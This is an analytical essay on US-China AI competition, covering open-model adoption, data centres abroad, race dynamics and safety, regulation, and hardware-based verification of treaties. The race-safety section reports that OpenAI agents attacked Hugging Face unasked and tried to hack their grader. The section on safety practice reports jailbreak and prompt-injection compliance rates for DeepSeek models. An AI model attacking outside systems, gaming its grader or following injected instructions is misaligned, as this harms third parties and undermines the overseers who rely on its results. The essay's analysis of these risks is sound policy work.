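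Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for most of the Chinese total. Luong counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, which are versions that other developers have adapted and re-uploaded. They are part of Luong's first "loop", in which wide use produces improvements that attract more users. Jin and colleagues found some support for this loop in the test results of almost 2,000 open models. The best adapted versions often matched or beat the originals, though the advantage was smaller for large models.

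But download counts don't show how many people use a model. Automated tests can download the same small model many times, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of people counts once. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Luong reports that the most downloaded model in late 2025 was a ByteDance model that writes captions for videos, so few people will discuss politics with it.

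Tokens are a better measure of use, but most of them come from agents. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that customers whose software behaved like an agent sent 79% of the tokens in November but made 21% of the requests. An agent rereads its instructions and files at every step, so the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens in October, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a human user.

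Open models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in late November. Seven Chinese developers had 87% of the open-model tokens, or about two-thirds of all tokens, over the last eight weeks of the study, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告：智能体吃掉79%的token，中国厂商包揽开源模型超八成用量* (2026). But closed models received almost three-quarters of the money, so an open-model token brought in about a tenth as much as a closed-model one.

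OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's figures exclude consumer apps and tokens that customers buy directly from developers or through the big cloud companies. Businesses with long contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic have less reason to use a platform whose main attraction is easy switching.

Estimates from Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, cover a broader market and are based partly on a September 2026 survey of about 400 decision-makers at US companies. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), open models had 19% of the tokens but only 4% of the spending. Chinese models accounted for 89% of that 4%. Anthropic had 55% of spending on access to models, and OpenAI had 31%.

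The difference in price is enough to explain the gap between tokens and money. Open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70:

open models' share of spending = (19 × 0.13) ÷ (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

Few businesses pay for open models. Fortune (2026) reports that 6.1% of the payments company Ramp's AI-buying customers paid for a platform that serves open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. Much of that money goes to the American company running the model rather than its Chinese developer. The low revenue leaves Chinese developers with less to spend on competing with their next models.

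Many companies give routine coding, summaries and customer service to cheap models and save expensive ones for hard problems, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). American companies can therefore earn most of the money by having more capable models, while Chinese models do much of the work.

Much of the scientific use of Chinese models is in China. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million papers and separated those that used a language model from those that only mentioned one. Among papers that used a single family of models, 37% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, compared with 9% of those with no Chinese link.

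Jin and colleagues counted mentions in titles and abstracts and found that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese models at similar rates. But researchers often mention a model only to compare it with others. In Dunivin's data, Qwen appears in 62% of the 2026 papers that use several model families but in 22% of those that use only one.

Of these measures, visits to chatbot sites come closest to showing whose answers people read. According to Luong, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits in December 2025, more than twelve times DeepSeek's 451 million. These figures are a year old and don't count people who use a Chinese model through another company's product.

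### Chips and data centres abroad

Chinese companies can spread their models without chips, but they need chips to export data centres. Huawei can't yet meet demand in China, so it has little hardware to spare for other countries.

American companies had a large lead abroad before the current shortage. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. They measured each country's role by the companies that operate the sites:

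| Operators | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |

American companies operated about 140 of the projects, and these were larger than average. They worked throughout the Americas and Europe and in parts of the Middle East. Chinese companies worked in fewer countries, mainly in Africa and South Asia, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Only five countries had both American and Chinese operators.

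The survey probably understates China's role. It is based on published reports, which are scarce for China, and projects worth 36% of the investment have no identified operator. It also measures investment rather than chips. But Chinese operators would need to run most of the projects whose operators are unknown to come close to the American share.

An operator's nationality matters because the US and China both have laws that can require their companies to hand over data stored abroad. A country might build a data centre on its own soil and still have to deal with those laws. If an American company runs a Chinese model, the US government has direct power over the operator, while the Chinese government has it only over the developer.

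Export controls can both limit and encourage the use of Chinese chips abroad. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, Huawei can build data centres in poorer countries because American chips meet part of China's demand. Stricter controls would keep more Huawei chips in China. But the American rule of November 2026 also makes it harder to sell Nvidia chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, which gives those countries a reason to look for another supplier.

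### Whether political values travel with the technology

Luong warns that Chinese models could become the default starting point for developers worldwide. China would then influence the design, data formats and security of AI systems abroad, and some of those systems would contain its censorship. DeepSeek has already influenced design by helping to make mixture-of-experts models common among large open models, but copying that design doesn't transfer the Chinese government's views on subjects such as Taiwan.

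A broader fear is that Chinese infrastructure makes authoritarian government more common. Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, internet governance researchers cited in Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI, compare this fear with the earlier American belief that the internet would spread democracy. The internet didn't bring democracy to China, Russia or Iran, and Yoo and Mueller see no better reason to expect a Chinese-style internet to increase repression in countries whose governments "have not already embraced authoritarianism".

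That condition leaves out the governments most likely to misuse AI. A government that already wants to monitor its critics could do so more cheaply with a capable model that reads messages or analyses video. The model would then increase repression without changing anyone's values. An American open model might serve the same purpose, so the effect would depend less on where the model was built than on what it can do and who may use it.

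Yoo and Mueller were also writing about networks, which carry other people's words. A language model produces its own, so it can influence its users more directly. The tests in the previous section found that Chinese models favour Beijing's positions, especially on Chinese politics and when people use them in Chinese.

Whether users abroad encounter this depends on what they ask. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and a guest asking for a refund is unlikely to get an answer that touches on the Communist Party. Someone who uses a Chinese chatbot to study history or follow the news is much more exposed, but visits to chatbot sites suggest that far more people use American ones for this.

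Companies can also retrain an open model, as Perplexity did with R1, but most don't. In Menlo's report, 10% of AI developers retrained models in 2026, up from 6% the year before, and 91% of the developers who did so relied on outside partners. Many Chinese models therefore probably keep their original political training when they are used in foreign products, even though removing much of it would be cheap.

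Ding thinks it is a mistake to imagine a wholly American AI system competing with a wholly Chinese one. Perplexity, an American company, has offered its subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model's behaviour on Perplexity depends on Moonshot's training, any changes Perplexity makes and the instructions it adds, so no single country's values explain it.

None of this evidence shows whether people or governments change their views after adopting foreign AI. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar groups that adopted different models. Luong argues mainly from how widely Chinese models have spread, while Yoo and Mueller argue mainly from the history of the internet.

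### What other countries say they want

Many governments say they want control over their own AI systems. Richardson and colleagues report that India's data centre policy calls for hosting data centres at home to protect national interests. The European Commission describes domestic data centres and cloud services as essential to European sovereignty. Governments can pursue either aim without choosing between American and Chinese values.

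Open weights help with part of this. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding a model's weights can keep using it whatever the supplier decides. That might matter because customers everywhere lost access to two of Anthropic's models overnight when the American order of June 2026 barred foreigners from using them. Nobody could have switched off a copy of Kimi running on a foreign government's own servers in the same way.

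A government that downloads a Chinese model still needs chips to run it. Those chips will most likely be American, and Washington can refuse to license the next shipment. The model's developer can also stop publishing new versions, which would leave the government with a model that still works but falls further behind each month. Countries that want to depend on neither power would have to train their own models, which takes much more compute than running someone else's.

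## What a close race or a wide lead does to safety

A developer with a comfortable lead can use some of that time for testing, while one with a rival close behind may be overtaken as it tests. If companies act accordingly, the balance of compute affects how carefully they build AI as well as who builds it first.

### How much time a lead buys

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to. They also tried to hack the program that graded their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could have done catastrophic damage, and called on developers to slow down. Amodei thought an extra year or two of work on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk.

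Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models one to eight months behind. If American developers stopped for a year and Chinese ones didn't, the lead would probably be gone before the year was up. So Amodei's plan needs a longer lead, slower Chinese progress or an agreement. Anthropic hopes to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which is about as much extra time as Amodei wants.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes American legislation to slow AI development, along with talks with China and continued export controls. Amodei argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that Washington has other ways to slow China, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei also backs three bills on chips. He rejects a full pause unless China joins it, and calls the chances of China joining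 "very low", according to *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (AsiaOne, 2026).

Parrack reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, that the American advantage consists of years of compute rather than a few months of research. A leading American developer with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart could match that developer's research compute with 29% of its own and use the rest for safety and security. If it used twice as much for research as the Chinese developer, it would still have 43% of its compute left, and it would improve its methods about 1.4 times as fast, by the square-root formula described earlier.

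In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks a year or two is far too little. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any plausible American lead. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and kept racing, the group would have American developers resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

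Most of this disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is. Nobody knows how long it would take to solve, so nobody can say how long a lead would need to be.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how competition affects caution in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and some maximum.
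- It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions cost speed.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, and a disaster is worth nothing to anyone.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.7. B is the weaker team, but it can win by choosing a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.8. B's AI would then have a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

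A can prevent this by taking fewer precautions itself. If both teams know both capabilities, A can be only as careful as this formula allows, up to a maximum of 1:

leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity

If A's lead is 0.4 and enmity is full (*e* = 1), B would rather risk almost anything than let A win, so A lowers its safety level to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With half as much enmity, A can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance falls to 20%. Doubling the lead to 0.8 while leaving enmity at 1 has the same effect.

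The number of teams also matters, and so does what they know. With a maximum capability of 2 and full enmity, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the best two are usually closer together, so the leader has less room for caution. (When teams hardly mind losing to each other, an extra one can reduce the risk slightly, because the winner is likely to be more capable.)

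More surprisingly, information about the teams' progress makes the race less safe. Two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's progress can both be careful, since neither has reason to think it is behind. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners on safety.

### From teams to countries

Applied to two countries, the formula supports export controls, because a wider lead leaves more room for safety. But the formula also includes enmity, so if controls increased both the American lead and Chinese enmity by half, the leader could be no more careful than before.

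The formula also depends on who is in second place. A leading American developer's closest rival is usually another American company, and holding China back doesn't widen the gap between them. China can still matter if American companies would mind losing to each other much less than losing to a Chinese company. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of an American rival with an enmity of 0.25, and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese rival with an enmity of 1. Competition with the American rival would allow a safety level of 0.8, and competition with the Chinese rival only 0.4, so the Chinese rival would set the limit despite being further behind.

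Some of the model's assumptions fit AI development badly. It has a single winner, and each team chooses its safety level only once. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which Parrack disputes. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. If so, developers have a selfish reason to be careful, at least up to a point.

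Not knowing who is ahead may also be more dangerous between states than between the teams in the model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could both overestimate their own strength and go to war, or one could attack because it feared being overtaken. Outside evaluations might therefore make companies race harder while making governments less likely to miscalculate.

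### What American developers have done with their lead

American developers have led since at least 2023, and for most of that time they used the lead mainly to develop AI faster. Anthropic estimates that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in July 2026, a small share compared with what Parrack thinks a leading developer could devote to it. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved towards them.

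Amodei admits to a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since a company at the front can pull others towards better safety practices but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. Mowshowitz is harsher, writing that Anthropic's example induces others to race towards superintelligence too.

Since September 2026, the companies have slowed down a little. OpenAI cancelled the release of one model over safety concerns and paused training of its most capable models, Parekh reports. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

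Lifland estimated what these waits would achieve if developers applied them throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay to pretraining would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model, with very wide ranges, and the one for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

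Even so, the voluntary steps take very little time compared with a lead of several months. American developers could do much more before China caught up, so competition with China can't be the main reason they have done so little. Competition with each other, the money at stake and honest disagreement about the danger are better explanations.

Lawmakers have done less, and Congress has not passed anything like the law Amodei proposes. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it never became law. California and New York have since adopted safety rules for frontier developers. Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill for the Congress that meets in January 2027. AI companies' chief executives have also signed a White House accord on superintelligence that encourages outside evaluators.

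### Rivalry as a reason to deregulate

Supporters of the ban on state rules warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for this reasoning, in which a country gives up safety oversight to stay ahead. Companies make the same argument. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

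Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true, and disputes all of them.

A lead has to last to be useful, and Abiri notes that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such percentages exaggerate how close the models are, but the lead is short when measured in months too. This also counts against Amodei's argument, because a lead that disappears quickly leaves little time for safety work.

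The argument also assumes that regulation slows innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Much of the research behind this claim is about environmental regulation, which has generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is encouraging, but it may not apply to a rule that stops a company from using its best model for three months. Unlike a requirement to install factory filters, such a rule is designed to slow the company down.

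Finally, moving faster has to make the country safer overall. Abiri thinks it does the opposite, because unregulated models would give adversaries better tools for propaganda, cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is the most convincing of the three objections when foreigners can steal, distil or download American models. It is less convincing for a model that only its developer can use, though such a model can still escape its developer's control, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

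The US lead seems to have hindered regulation at least as often as it has given the government time to regulate. While the United States was ahead, American politicians used the fear of losing the lead to resist rules, and a wider lead might not change that. In the racing model, the leader becomes more careful as soon as its lead is large enough. Real leaders also have shareholders and domestic rivals, who may press them to keep moving fast even when they are well ahead.

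### Safety practice in the two countries

On some measures, Chinese developers clearly take less care over safety than American ones, as we would expect if a Chinese lead would be more dangerous.

The US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, described earlier, also tested how the models handled harmful requests. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of writing prompts that gets around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

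The gap would probably be smaller without the jailbreak, and American developers may have trained their models to resist that particular technique. But the difference between 94% and 8% is too large for these two factors to explain fully.

A shortage of compute doesn't explain it either. Training a model to refuse takes very little compute, and Chinese developers already train their models to refuse political requests. They could probably make their models much better at refusing to help criminals if the state or their customers insisted.

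Chinese companies also publish less about dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter AI safety, reviewed seven companies for its *AI Safety Index* in summer 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial tests for risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), didn't, but neither did Meta or xAI. In the winter edition, which covered three Chinese companies, the same three American companies got a C or C+, while Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies got a D or D-.

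The difference between the best American companies and the rest is larger than the difference between the countries. Companies also score higher on the index for voluntary disclosure, which is less common in China, where developers answer to regulators instead.

Those regulators have more legal power over public chatbots than their American counterparts, but most of the pass marks described earlier concern the content of answers, such as illegal political speech or discrimination. China's September 2025 AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 also covers loss of human control and help with biological or chemical weapons, but it isn't binding. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but sets no detailed requirements for frontier models.

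The events of 2026 make the American advantage look less certain. Tests of harmful requests measure whether a model will help a bad user, not whether agents will break into other organisations' systems on their own, as OpenAI's did. More capable models can cause more harm this way, so a country at the frontier runs risks that a follower doesn't yet face. Chinese developers usually publish their models' weights, so users can remove any safeguards.

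### Do chip controls make cooperation harder?

Amodei's September essay asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, and the headline of Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, sums up its criticism. A government would understandably distrust an offer to slow down together from people who also want to keep it behind.

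Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but that American efforts to win such a race could persuade it to start one. They recommend that the United States improve safety on its own and together with China, and avoid provoking China.

But four years of export controls haven't ended cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires much less of either side than a limit on development would, so it shows little more than that the two governments can talk.

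The terms of a limit would be hard to agree on. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. The United States would then be using controls to bargain, which works only if it is willing to relax them in return.

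Earlier estimates are that the United States has about 14.4 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million. If both sides agreed to use only half their chips for AI research, the ratio would stay at about five to one and China would remain second. If both agreed to use no more than 2.8 million, the United States could use only about a fifth of its chips for research and would lose its advantage there. A deal would have to fall between these two limits, perhaps with a limit on research but not on running finished models for customers.

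### Using chips to check an agreement

Neither government would trust the other to keep to a treaty, so both would need a way to detect cheating. Chips are easier to monitor than algorithms because large training runs need a lot of hardware and electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of using hardware to monitor, verify or enforce limits, and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

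Some methods already work, at least roughly. Cloud companies record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large data centre, though not what it is doing. Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has tested it systematically against operators who are trying to hide the training.

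Even at that accuracy, most accusations could be false. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 clusters, ten of which are hosting secret training runs, and the software is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. It would catch nine or ten of the cheats and accuse about 50 innocent operators. Inspectors would have to visit all of them, and a government with secrets to protect might refuse.

A more reliable approach is to build a meter into each chip. In one design, thousands of small security blocks count down an allowance of computation, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would add up to 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the total on an H100. Current Nvidia chips count their operations, but those counters are meant for finding faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them.

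Ansari argues that meters would be good enough if inspectors could tell when someone had interfered with them, even if they could be broken. International nuclear inspections work this way.

Timing is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If work began in 2026, enough meters would be in place between late 2031 and 2034. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. An agreement in the next few years would therefore have to rely on electricity records, satellite images, cloud companies' data and on-site inspectors.

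Waiting for better meters could make this kind of monitoring harder, because it is easiest while a few companies make almost all advanced chips. The US government could require meters in Nvidia's chips, but Huawei would have to agree to put them in its own. If export controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei, American chips that inspectors could monitor would make up a smaller share of China's supply.

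A limit on compute would also become looser every year. Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year. At that rate, a treaty that capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP would, a year later, allow models that would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP when it was signed. Capping research compute as well should slow the search for better methods, and Lifland favours such caps.

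Amodei prefers limits based on what models can do, with a government agency blocking models whose safeguards are too weak. Such limits wouldn't loosen as methods improve, and they would reward developers for making models safer. But foreign inspectors would have to test the models inside the companies that built them. Counting chips would be much less intrusive, so both governments may find it easier to accept.
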